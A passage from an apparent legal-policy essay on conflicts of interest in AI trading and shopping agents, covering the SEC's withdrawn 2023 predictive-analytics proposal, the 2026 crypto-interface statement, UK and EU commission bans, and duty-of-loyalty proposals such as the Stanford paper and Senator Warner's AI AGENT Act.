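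A firm that found such a conflict, or reasonably should have found it, had to promptly eliminate it or neutralise its effect. For example, an automated adviser that steers clients into its own funds when cheaper ones are available could eliminate the conflict by removing the data that identifies which funds are its own. Or it could neutralise the conflict by keeping the data but giving enough extra weight to cost and risk-adjusted return that ownership no longer changed the outcome. The firm also had to keep written records and review its procedures every year. The SEC made an exception for conflicts that exist only because a firm wants people to open accounts, since every firm needs customers.

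Firms could not satisfy the last step by disclosing the conflict. The SEC argued that software interacts with investors so often, and adapts to them so quickly, that accurate disclosure might have to be "lengthy, highly technical, and variable". A biased model could also reach a whole customer base before anyone noticed. The SEC added that firms can test software with and without a conflicted factor and then correct it, which is hard to do with a human adviser.

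### An app that prompts people to trade

Suppose a brokerage app has a million customers and uses a model to decide when to send each one a notification about a share. The company charges no commission but earns 50 cents per trade from market makers, and it trained the model to maximize the number of trades.

The model is a covered technology because it guides investment behaviour, and each notification is an investor interaction. There is also a conflict even though the model has no data on the company's revenue, because the SEC said that encouraging more trading counts as indirectly considering revenue if the firm profits from the trades.

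The company runs an A/B test to find out whether the conflict harms customers. Customers who get notifications from this model make three trades a month on average, compared with two for those who get them from a version with no trading goal. The extra monthly trade brings in $6 per customer per year, or $6 million if the company uses the first model for everyone. Suppose each extra trade costs the customer $1 through the spread and the shares do no better than the ones they replaced. Customers are then $12 a year worse off on average, and the company has put its interest ahead of theirs.

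The company could retrain the model to send only notifications that customers have asked for. Or it could keep the trading goal, add a penalty for customers' costs, and repeat the test until the harm disappeared. Replacing the trading goal with the number of times people open the app would not work if that number stands in for trades, because the SEC said that swapping one such factor for another does not eliminate the conflict.

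A prompt to investors can also be allowed despite a conflict. The SEC described software that tells investors to hold steady during a volatile market, but only after customers have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning money. The trigger reflects the firm's revenue, so there is a conflict, but the firm could reasonably conclude that the message helps investors avoid panic selling.

Existing law might not cover harmful practices that don't involve a recommendation. The best-interest rule for brokers applies to recommendations, and Robinhood told the SEC in 2021 that its self-directed model fell outside that rule. In his *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, then-SEC chairman Gary Gensler said that investors might lack established protections when an interaction falls short of advice. The advocacy group Better Markets made the same case in *SEC's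 Predictive Data Analytics Rule Will Help Eliminate Conflicts of Interest*, citing Robinhood's $7.5 million payment to settle Massachusetts regulators' allegations that it had used game-like features to lure inexperienced investors into harmful trading.

### What the proposal would have meant for AI agents

Robinhood's in-app agents fit the 2023 definitions closely. Robinhood would be using a licensed language model to interact with customers, and an agent trading without approval would be exercising discretion over their accounts. The company would have had to check whether its instructions to the model, its default data or the model itself favoured frequent trading, options or shares with wide spreads.

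This would have been difficult with a language model. The SEC acknowledged that a firm may not know what is in a model trained on text from across the internet, or which data affected a given answer. It said this would not excuse the firm, which might have to limit how it used the model or stop using it. The SEC also suggested building in features that explain the model's reasoning, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its choice. Testing what the agent buys is more reliable, because the firm can change one incentive at a time and compare thousands of simulated portfolios.

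The proposal had a larger gap where users bring their own agents. It would have applied to broker-dealers and advisers that were registered with the SEC or required to be. If the developer of a general chatbot is not an adviser, the rule would not have covered it, and Robinhood could have argued that the customer, not the broker, was using the technology. In June 2026, Foster and Sherman asked the SEC to revisit the issues behind the proposal, but their question about developers would remain open unless a new version applied more broadly.

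### Objections to the proposal and its withdrawal

Critics mainly objected to the proposal's breadth. In her dissent, *Through the Looking Glass*, Commissioner Peirce (2023) asked whether the SEC really meant to cover Excel spreadsheets and the formulas used to price securities. ICI's *SEC's Anti-Tech Proposal Threatens Innovation for Investors* (2023) added retirement calculators and lists of securities to watch. The SEC had anticipated some of this and said firms with simple tools could take simple steps. But a firm would still have had to examine and document every tool before learning that most were harmless. The SEC asked commenters whether to limit the rule to AI and predictive analytics, or to advice and recommendations. Either limit would have met much of this objection, though the second would have excluded many trading prompts.

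Peirce also found the SEC's estimates of compliance time hard to reconcile with the process the agency described. As she quotes them, a firm with simple technology would spend 25 hours at first and 12.5 hours afterwards, while a firm with complex technology would spend 350 hours and then 175. She predicted that small firms would give up useful software, and asked how a firm could know that it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* calls the proposal "entirely unworkable".

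Peirce's most basic disagreement was about disclosure. She wrote that US securities regulation assumes informed investors can think for themselves, and that the SEC was treating them as unable to resist a well-designed prompt. ICI likewise objected that investors would lose the chance to judge a conflict for themselves. This argument works better for a single large conflict, such as an adviser's commission on a fund, than for an app that tests thousands of prompts and keeps those that produce the most trades. Even a careful customer could do little with a notice that the app may influence them.

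Others thought the rule unnecessary. ICI considered the existing duties of advisers and brokers sufficient. In *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, argues that the SEC's economic analysis did not demonstrate a tangible problem. The SEC's main enforcement example, the Schwab case, was weak evidence about predictive software because people had set the cash levels. In a supplemental letter, Better Markets replied that these criticisms lacked merit because firms can now collect data on customers' preferences and trading patterns and use it to target them. This shows that firms can exploit a conflict, but not how often they do.

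The SEC withdrew the proposal after the agency's leadership changed. *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), a notice dated 12 June, withdraws it along with other proposals and gives no reason specific to this one. The withdrawal took effect on 17 June. Any future rule on the subject would need a new proposal.

### The 2026 statement on crypto trading interfaces

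On 13 April 2026, SEC staff set strict conditions on how another kind of software earns money. Some websites and apps help people trade crypto assets that count as securities. The user specifies the trade, the software turns it into code that a blockchain can read, and the user signs it from a self-custodial wallet, whose keys the provider does not control. The staff said they would not object if providers of such interfaces operated without registering as brokers, as long as they met 12 conditions. Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026) reprints the staff's statement.

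The statement is useful as a list of what the staff consider neutral software, although they did not write it for AI agents and it would not cover an agent that buys ordinary shares through Robinhood. The table applies the 12 conditions, some of them grouped, to two imaginary agents that trade crypto securities, one that chooses the investments and one that only prepares trades the user has fully specified.

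| Condition | Agent that chooses investments | Agent that prepares the user's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Users can change default settings and receive educational material | Could meet it | Could meet it |
| No soliciting of specific trades | Fails if it suggests trades | Meets it |
| Provider selects default trading venues; it discloses any affiliated venue and connects to it on the same terms as outsiders do | Could meet it | Could meet it |
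| Users can see and sort alternative routes for a trade, without commentary such as "best price" | Fails if it picks the route or praises it | Could meet it, but a chatbot would have to decline to say which route is best |
| Software follows objective parameters, disclosed in advance, that outsiders can verify | Very likely fails | Could meet it if ordinary code, not the language model, builds the order |
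| No discretion over trades or market information | Fails | Meets it if the user sets every term |
| Fixed charge to the user, the same for every product, route, venue and counterparty | A flat subscription would fit; a charge by the token might not | Same |
| Policies for vetting venues and default settings, and disclosure of fees, conflicts and limits | Could meet it | Could meet it |

The statement also lists nine services that disqualify a provider from its protection, including making investment recommendations, having access to users' funds, and taking or routing orders. An agent that chose investments would be disqualified for making recommendations alone. Even the simpler agent could be disqualified if the user let it sign transactions from the wallet, because that would give it access to the funds.

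The condition on charges in the SEC staff's statement comes closest to removing a conflict by rule. An agent that charged half a percent on every asset would meet it, but one that earned 1 percent on one asset and a quarter of 1 percent on another would not. Regulators have traditionally treated a charge per trade as a sign that a company is a broker, and WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* calls the staff's acceptance of such charges a notable departure. A flat percentage removes the provider's reason to prefer one product to another, but the provider still earns more when people trade more. The statement addresses this mainly by forbidding the provider from soliciting particular trades.

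Providers cannot take payment for order flow either, but two law firms describe this limit differently. Fallon, Wink and colleagues (2026) at Latham & Watkins write in *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* that the provider may not receive compensation from anyone except the user. Lawyers at WilmerHale write that the provider may not receive compensation from others based on the size, value or occurrence of a transaction. On this narrower reading, a provider might be allowed to take a fee for displaying an advertisement, though not for a completed trade, which could matter for agents funded by advertising.

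Fallon and colleagues doubt that many providers could meet all the conditions, especially the continuing audits of trading venues and the ban on payment for order flow. They also report that Peirce, who had dissented from the 2023 proposal, commended the statement for narrowing the definition of a broker, although she would prefer a more permanent approach. Her two positions are consistent because the 2023 proposal would have imposed duties on every broker and adviser, whereas the statement offers relief to companies that choose to limit their income and functions.

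The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers, banks and asset managers, criticized the SEC staff's statement on 16 June. SIFMA's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026) calls it a major change from the historical interpretation of "broker" and says it leaves unclear what combination of activities would trigger registration. SIFMA wants the SEC to make a formal rule after public comment. It also warns that unregistered providers would be outside the SEC's surveillance, so the agency might discover harm only after it had happened. SIFMA's members would compete with these providers, but the point about surveillance is sound, because nobody routinely inspects an unregistered company to check that its charges are neutral. The staff's statement does not bind the SEC, and it lapses after five years unless the SEC acts sooner.

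### Commission bans in Britain and the European Union

Britain has tried a broader ban with human advisers. Since 31 December 2012, a reform called the Retail Distribution Review has barred them from taking commission from product providers when they recommend retail investments to new clients. They agree a fee with the client instead. In the earlier example of two funds, the adviser would earn nothing from either fund's manager, so would have no reason to prefer fund A.

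Before the reform, a typical actively managed fund charged investors about 1.5 percent a year. The manager kept roughly half, the adviser received about 0.5 percent, and the platform that held the investment took the rest. On £50,000, the adviser's share came to £250 a year, which many clients never noticed. Fund managers then introduced commission-free share classes that charged around 0.75 percent.

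The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the results for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in 2014 and found that product prices had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions. Sales had shifted from products that used to pay high commission to those that had paid little or none, which is good evidence that commissions had been influencing recommendations. The cost of advice rose for some clients, so the fall in product prices overstates what they saved.

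The effect on access is harder to measure. The number of retail investment advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, but the reform also raised the qualifications advisers needed, and several banks were closing their advice services. Europe Economics found little sign in 2014 that advice had become much harder to get, but a 2016 review by the Treasury and the FCA reported that the share of advisory firms asking for a minimum portfolio of more than £100,000 had risen from about 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015. A fee of half a percent on £20,000 is £100 a year, which pays for very little of an adviser's time. Commissions had let firms use money from large clients to cover part of the cost of serving small ones.

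The FCA has since tried to fill this gap with targeted support, a service it scheduled to begin in April 2026. The service lets firms suggest products to groups of customers in similar circumstances without giving each person full advice.

A commission ban might do less damage to the business of AI agents than it did to that of human advisers. Once an agent exists, advising one more person costs little, so a small account can be worth serving for a modest fee. But many people use chatbots for free, and a company that lost commissions might turn to advertising, which creates its own conflicts.

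The European Union chose a partial ban. Since January 2018, advisers who call themselves independent, and firms that manage portfolios at their own discretion, have been barred from keeping third-party commissions. Other advisers can keep them if they disclose the payment and use it to improve the service to the client. For AI agents, the rule on discretionary managers may matter most. If an agent picked and traded investments without asking the user each time, its operator would probably be managing a portfolio under EU law, and so could not keep commissions. The operator could avoid that ban by having the user approve each trade, as long as it did not call its advice independent.

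The European Commission considered a wider ban on commissions. It estimated that investment products with commissions cost retail investors about 35 percent more on average than products without them, though part of the difference pays for advice. After opposition from several governments and much of the industry, it proposed in May 2023 to ban commissions only on sales made without advice. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states replaced even that ban with stricter tests for commissions.

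The EU banned payment for order flow in a law that took effect in March 2024. Countries where the practice was already established could allow it for domestic customers until the end of June 2026. British regulators have treated such payments as incompatible with their conflict rules since 2012. These payments are Robinhood's largest incentive to encourage trading in the United States, and brokers in London and Frankfurt can no longer receive them.

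### Self-preferencing and shopping agents

For shopping, the nearest European equivalent is the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. The European Commission decides which companies and services the Act covers, and it designated Amazon's marketplace in 2023. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

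The Act's definition of ranking suits AI agents well because it applies whatever technology presents the results, even if the user sees only one. An assistant that answered a request for batteries by naming Amazon's own brand could therefore be ranking products. But the ban does not stop other sellers from paying for a better position, and a company that the Commission has not designated can still favour its own products. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services that may qualify, so the Commission could designate a large shopping agent without new legislation.

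A ban on self-preferencing can be enforced without finding a payment, unlike a commission ban. A model that learned in training to favour its developer's products could break the rule even if nobody had paid for the preference or intended it. The 2023 SEC proposal would similarly have required brokers and advisers to test for their own interests as well as for money received from others.

British and European authorities have started to consider AI agents specifically, mostly without proposing new bans. In March 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's financial regulators, warned investors about relying on public AI tools for investment decisions. That July, the European Commission asked for views on how the Digital Markets Act should deal with AI. It also consulted separately on a planned Digital Fairness Act, which would cover manipulative design and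 unfair personalization in online shopping.

In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google's search business a special status that lets the regulator set rules for its conduct, but left out the Gemini assistant for the time being. In January 2026, it proposed requiring Google to rank search results fairly. In March, it published guidance on AI agents and consumer law, telling businesses they are responsible for what their agents do, much as they are for what their employees do. The FCA began a review in January of how AI could change retail financial services, including through agents that act for consumers. As first announced, none of these measures would stop a shopping agent's operator from taking commission on what the agent buys.

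## The case for a duty of loyalty on companies that run AI agents

A ban on commissions covers only the payments that lawmakers named, and the British and European bans apply only to investments. Supporters of a duty of loyalty would instead require companies that run AI agents to accept a general obligation to each user. A company's agent could not serve the company at the user's expense, no matter how the company earned its money. The duty could cover purchases as well as investments, and conflicts that no regulator has yet described.

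### Information fiduciaries

The idea predates AI agents. In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued that companies such as Google and Facebook should count as "information fiduciaries". He thought the users of large online companies were in a similar position to patients, who have to tell a doctor private things to get treatment and can't easily judge whether the doctor uses the information well. These companies know a great deal about their users, reveal little about themselves and invite trust. Balkin proposed that they owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor's, because people don't expect a search engine to look after their health. Mainly, the duties would stop a company from winning people's trust and then using their data against them.

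Balkin also had a constitutional reason. A law that limits what a company does with information may limit its speech, which the First Amendment protects. But courts have long accepted rules that bar lawyers from publishing their clients' secrets. If online companies had a comparable relationship with their users, Congress could regulate their use of data with less risk that courts would strike down the law.

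Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard suggested that companies accept these duties in exchange for a federal law that would override many state and local privacy rules. Congress never adopted the idea. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, sees it as the forerunner of the loyalty provisions in a current Senate bill. She adds that a disloyal agent can do more harm than an advertisement based on someone's data. The agent may already have paid for something, while a person who sees an advertisement still has to decide to buy.

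### The Stanford proposal

In August 2026, Genasci Smith, Wu and King of Stanford University applied the idea to AI agents. In *Designing Loyalty*, they argue that both developers and operators should owe users a duty of loyalty, especially where the stakes are high. They think disclosure helps but is not enough, because users may never see the options an agent passed over and may have told it not to stop for approval.

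Proponents place the duty of loyalty on companies because software is not a legal person and owns nothing. A court could find that an agent had wrongly cost its user $500, but the agent would have no money to pay it back.

Agency law probably does not already impose this duty, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. Under that law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, and owes the principal loyalty. Software does not qualify as an agent because the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. The company behind the software probably is not the user's agent either, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. A ChatGPT user can give it instructions but has no say in how OpenAI trains it. A company that claims to transact for its users comes closer to being their agent, but the researchers still think the duty would need a statute or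 a regulation.

They list four obligations:

- Companies would disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence an agent's decisions.
- Companies would keep their agents from steering users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. An agent that booked an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones would break this rule.
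- Companies would use the data an agent gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else, such as advertising or model training.
- Companies would get the user's agreement before an agent took certain high-stakes actions.

The obligation on data may be the broadest. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. By the same reasoning, a shopping agent's operator would not be allowed to study its users' purchases from rival shops to improve its own business, even if every user got exactly what they asked for. The researchers' main example is Amazon's Buy for Me, which lets Amazon see what people buy on other companies' websites. They show that Amazon has an incentive to exploit this data and to steer users, but offer no evidence that it does either.

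The duty would apply only when an agent uses authority the user has delegated for a task, and only within that task. The researchers take this limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, the federal law on workplace pensions, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An employer can owe loyalty to its workers when it picks investments for their pension plan but not when it sets their wages. Similarly, an operator would owe loyalty when its agent booked a flight but not when the same software explained how planes fly.

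With this limit, the duty would cover the agents that Robinhood hosts, which plainly act on delegated authority. Adviser law is most uncertain about these agents. Coinbase Advisors only recommends, so it might fall outside the Stanford duty, but it has already accepted an adviser's duties.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with health care and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist. Those are probably the easiest places to begin, but starting there would leave Amazon's assistant, their main example, for later.

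### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act), a federal law that would cover shopping from the start. He released a discussion draft on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The Congressional Record (2026) lists no other sponsor.

The introduced bill has the same title and length as the draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main provisions in it, including duties that users cannot waive. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where the firm expects it to change. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

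The official purpose of Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act is to promote competition. Warner's 2019 ACCESS Act would have let people appoint an outside service to manage their social media settings (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The new bill extends this approach to AI agents. A user could appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings on a large platform, and the platform would have to admit the agent on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. Because the agent might hold the user's passwords and card details, the bill attaches duties to this right of access.

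The draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Amazon qualifies. Robinhood does not, so an agent that traded only there would be outside the Act. An assistant that shopped on Amazon and also traded on Robinhood would be covered, and the duties mention financial accounts. But the draft doesn't make clear whether those duties would apply to the assistant's trading on Robinhood.

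How the duties apply to a platform's own assistant is also somewhat unclear. Goodman writes that Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served the consumer, but Davis Wright Tremaine reads the draft bill as assuming that consumers get their agents from third parties. The draft somewhat supports Goodman's reading, because it lets the FTC set special terms for large platforms' own agents.

### Registration and certification

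Under the draft, a provider is anyone who operates or offers an agent covered by the Act. Providers must register with the FTC before their agents can use a platform's interface. The FTC may let them register by declaring that they comply (self-attestation). The FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC can deregister a provider that breaks the rules, and platforms can refuse agents from unregistered providers.

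The definition of a provider includes people who run an agent only for themselves. A programmer with a homemade agent would have to register before letting it shop on Amazon, although adviser law does not regulate such a person. The definition does not clearly cover a developer that only licenses its model to other companies, whereas the Stanford proposal would bind developers as well as operators.

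Certification would give providers some protection from the FTC. An independent body would publish standards at least as strict as the Act's duties and periodically check whether agents met them. A certificate in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would need evidence to show that a certified agent had not complied.

The draft disqualifies any certification body that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one of them. A body that earned a fifth of its revenue from each of five providers would still qualify, even though it would have an obvious reason to keep all five happy. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict because bond issuers pay for the ratings.

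The draft also tells the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for credentials that show who an agent acts for and what it may do. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't require registered providers to use these standards, and they would make doing so a condition of registration.

### The duties in section 3(g)

Section 3(g) sets out what an agent must and must not do:

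- It may not act in a way that benefits itself to the user's detriment, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or conflicts with the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must protect the user's data and use it only as the delegated service requires, which rules out advertising, profiling and sale.
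- It must keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request.
- It may not pass its authority to another company's agent or AI system without the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the recipient must owe the same duties.

The words "fiduciary" and "loyalty" come from Warner's office, which in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) promises agents that owe "a duty of loyalty to their user". The Senate draft uses neither word. This could matter in court, because a judge applying section 3(g) would have to begin with its wording instead of drawing on centuries of cases about fiduciary duty.

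The draft places the duties on the software, which Genasci Smith and colleagues advise against. It forbids conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", and defines a custodial user agent as software. Software does not collect commissions, so a company could argue that only the company benefited. A court would probably reject this argument because the ban would then prohibit almost nothing, but Congress could avoid the problem by adding the word "provider".

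Providers have their own duty to take reasonable measures to keep their agents in compliance. For enforcement purposes, the draft attributes an agent's violations to the provider when they form a pattern or practice. This protects a company from heavy penalties for one odd mistake, but a user who is harmed by a single bad purchase may be unable to show that the provider did anything wrong.

The ban on foreseeable harm would need clarifying before it could apply to investing. Almost any share can fall, so a loss is foreseeable whenever an agent buys one, and a literal reading of the clause could forbid ordinary investments. Under adviser law, the test is whether the advice was suitable when the adviser gave it, which avoids this problem. The FTC could adopt a similar reading in its regulations.

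The records would give users only limited help. A log of actions would show that an agent bought a particular product, but the draft does not require the log to list the products the agent rejected or the reasons. Goodman doubts that companies could reliably supply the reasons yet.

The limit on passing authority to others could extend the Act to some developers. If using another company's model counts as transferring the user's authority to it, Amazon would need the user's specific permission to run its shopping assistant on Anthropic's model, and the model would have to meet the same duties. If it counts only as using a tool, the limit would mainly cover agents that delegate to other agents.

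### Enforcement

The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. That would allow it to seek civil penalties and refunds, and so avoid some of the limits the Supreme Court placed on it in 2021. Each affected user counts as a separate violation, and penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, so a fault that affected 10,000 users could in theory cost a provider more than $500 million.

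Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits would do too little on their own. A user rarely sees that an agent has steered them, and the loss from any one purchase is usually small. But relying on the FTC makes enforcement depend on who runs the agency. Goodman notes that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire members of independent commissions, and she thinks some of the draft's provisions, especially registration, may assume too much independence from the president.

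The bill also leaves open who pays for an agent's mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected. The provider may not have been disloyal, and the bill does not specify how to split the loss among the user, hotel, platform and provider.

The draft also does not explain how its duties would fit with securities law. It would require the FTC to coordinate its regulations with three banking and consumer finance agencies but not with the SEC, which is mentioned only as a member of a working group on fraud, misuse and mistakes. A registered adviser whose agent also used a large platform could therefore face two sets of duties, with different rules on what its clients can agree to.

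### What a user can agree to

Adviser law lets clients accept many particular conflicts after full disclosure, though they can't sign away the whole duty of loyalty. A client can, for example, hire an adviser who recommends only the adviser's own funds. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson 2026) quotes a definition of loyalty that also allows for consent, since it forbids self-dealing "without the beneficiary's consent". But under the AI AGENT Act, a Senate draft, no one can waive, limit or modify the duties "by contract, by terms of service, or by any form of user consent".

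Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a home printer that prints on both sides. Printer A costs $150 and printer B costs $170, and both would suit the user equally well. The agent buys A, even though its operator would earn a 10 percent referral fee ($17) from the shop selling B and only 4 percent ($6) from the shop selling A.

The operator has earned $6, and the user has paid the lowest price for a suitable printer. The draft seems to allow this without the user's consent because the fee did not harm the user. In its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, Warner's office says affiliate links could be acceptable as long as the agent does not put its own interests above the consumer's.

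An adviser in the same position would have to disclose the different fees and obtain informed consent, because the fees create a conflict even though the adviser chose the cheaper printer. The draft is more lenient than adviser law in this case because it has no express duty to disclose a referral fee, although a user might argue that a secret fee went against their reasonable expectations. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require disclosure.

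Now suppose the shop selling A pays no fee. The operator tells new users plainly that its agent considers only shops that pay the operator, and that cheaper products may be sold elsewhere. The user agrees, and the agent buys B. The operator earns $17, and the user pays $20 more than they needed to.

Adviser law would probably permit the equivalent arrangement if the client understood it and the advice was otherwise sound. The draft would probably forbid it, because the operator gained at the user's expense and the user's agreement is no defence. The operator probably could not avoid the ban by arguing that the user directed the agent to use only those shops, since the draft lists the ban on self-dealing separately from the duty to follow directions. If a direction could override the ban, operators would rewrite their waivers as instructions.

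This strictness can leave some users worse off. A user who makes three such purchases a year loses $60. If the alternative is an unbiased agent at $8 a month, or $96 a year, the user would save $36 by using the biased one, but the draft prohibits that choice. Its defenders can answer that users have no practical way to know whether they lose $60 or $300 a year, because they never see printer A. Operators would also keep other sources of income. The draft lets them charge users a fee, and Warner's office suggests contextual advertising, which is based on the current request rather than a profile of the user.

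The Stanford proposal is closer to adviser law on this point because it would let users consent to the use of their data for advertising or model training. The draft bans secondary commercial uses even for users who would agree to them.

### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

The best-known objection to information fiduciaries comes from *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia. They argued that Balkin's proposal ignored the duties companies already owe. Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Facebook earned nearly all its revenue from advertising that depended on holding users' attention and collecting their data. Khan and Pozen thought such a company could not be loyal to both its users and its shareholders,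 because it made money for its shareholders through the practices that harmed its users. Doctors usually face less of a conflict, since they can earn a living by treating patients well.

Balkin replied that directors have to pursue profit within the law. A factory's directors cannot dump waste in a river just to raise the share price. If Congress required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply, and shareholders could not demand profits that came from breaching that duty. This seems right as a matter of law. But managers would still have a financial reason to read the duty as narrowly as possible, and it would be hard to catch them if the bias in the company's favor was inside a model.

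Genasci Smith and colleagues respond that companies in health care and finance already owe duties to patients and clients, and that those duties sometimes override what the companies owe shareholders. Many listed companies manage money for clients under the 1940 Act. However, Schwab's automated service owed its clients a fiduciary duty throughout the years when, according to the SEC, it set their cash levels for its own benefit.

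The objection is therefore weaker for some agents than for others. A company that charges a flat subscription can serve its users well and still make a profit, but one that depends on referral fees or sponsored answers would have to give up part of its income. Amazon would have to run a loyal shopping assistant inside its own shop. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that duties like those in the bill could push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees, which would reduce the conflict Khan and Pozen describe. That shift might also leave people who will not pay a subscription with fewer agents to choose from.

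Khan and Pozen also worried that a fiduciary duty would draw attention away from the size and market power of the largest platforms. The AI AGENT Act partly addresses this concern because it combines its duties with a right to use a competitor's agent. A user who did not trust Alexa could send another company's agent to shop on Amazon. The Stanford proposal has no comparable right of access.

### What loyalty would require of design

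Benjamin Lange argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that a company can take on a duty of loyalty through the way it designs a product. In his account, a fiduciary relationship begins when one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. A developer makes such an undertaking when it builds an assistant that remembers its users, seems attentive to their concerns and invites them to depend on it. Lange holds that this can bind the developer even if the terms of service deny it. If he is right, disclaimers like Robinhood's would not settle what a company owes its users, although a US court might give the written terms more weight than he does.

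Lange's test covers different cases from the Stanford one. He considers what a system is for, how much users reveal to it and how long they are meant to keep using it. A general assistant that someone has used for months, and that holds a lot of their personal information, would qualify even if it only gave advice. An agent that made one purchase for a first-time user might not. The purchase would be the clearer case under the Stanford proposal, because the user had delegated it.

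When several companies are involved, Lange assigns each one duties according to what it controls. If Robinhood instructed an in-app agent to favour options, Robinhood would be responsible for that breach of loyalty. The model's developer would be responsible if it had trained the model in a way that rewarded longer sessions over better answers. Lange leaves aside open-weight models that people run for themselves.

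Lange identifies a conflict that can arise without commissions. Developers may train assistants to keep users engaged or satisfied, and what keeps people talking is not always good for them. Lange argues that a developer can breach its duty this way even if no user is harmed. Drawing on fiduciary law, he says developers should eliminate such a conflict, neutralise its effect or stop the activity. The SEC's 2023 proposal for brokers and advisers also let firms choose between eliminating a conflict and neutralising its effect. The operator of the agent that buys printers could refuse referral fees, or hide them from the model and then test whether its choices changed when the fees did. If neither worked, the operator would stop offering the agent for products that carry referral fees.

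Erickson calls a related approach "fiduciary design". Balkin based his duties largely on the information companies hold, but Erickson bases them on software that presents itself as an understanding, competent adviser. He would have the software disclose a conflict whenever a reasonable person would think its owner's interests had compromised it, perhaps in a line at the top of the answer. An assistant whose company had taken money from payday lenders would have to say so before advising on a small-business loan. If the conflict were serious enough, the assistant could decline to advise and explain why.

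Erickson rejects the objection that a conversational agent is just a tool and so can't be expected to be loyal. He argues that, unlike a hammer, it gives personal advice on every part of someone's life, and that in any case the duty could rest on the companies that design and deploy the software. He takes more seriously the risk that a loyal agent would become overbearing. He would let it give a user information about vaping along with a warning, for example, and refuse only egregious requests. A trading agent designed this way might warn a user about a risky option and then buy it, which the Senate draft's ban on foreseeable harm might not allow.

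Even a company that wanted to comply could find it hard to prove that its agent was loyal. Goodman points out that people weigh price against quality, status and ethics, often without stating their priorities, so an agent has to guess. If it buys printer B for $170, it may have done so because B's ink would cost less over time, or the $17 fee may have influenced it. She warns that an honest mistake about what the user wanted could be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing. One purchase will rarely show whether the fee mattered, so a regulator would probably need A/B tests like those the SEC suggested in 2023, with the fees switched between products.

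## The case that AI agents are too unlike advisers for the comparison to hold

Critics think the three views so far leave out too much by treating an AI agent, or the company behind it, as a kind of adviser that needs the right duties. Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, set out much of their legal case in a five-part series for the news service Law360 in 2026. In the final part, quoted in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Hall writes that the categories of securities regulation "assume that the regulated activities are performed by humans, in firms". He wants Congress to act promptly, and contrasts this with the government's trial-and-error enforcement on crypto.

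Critics can point to five differences between agents and advisers. Each needs its own answer, because a difference can require a new kind of rule without making the comparison useless.

### Preferences with no payment behind them

When an adviser favours fund A because it pays the adviser $375 more, an inspector can find that incentive in a contract. A language model has no savings and collects no commission, but it can still favour some investments, possibly because of its training data.

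Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested six models on 427 S&P 500 companies. For each company, they used a seventh model to invent equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling, each predicting a 5 percent price move. They then asked each of the six models ten times whether to buy or sell. Scores ranged from 0, for an even split, to 1, for the same answer every time. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest quarter. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.43 and 0.40 for the same groups.

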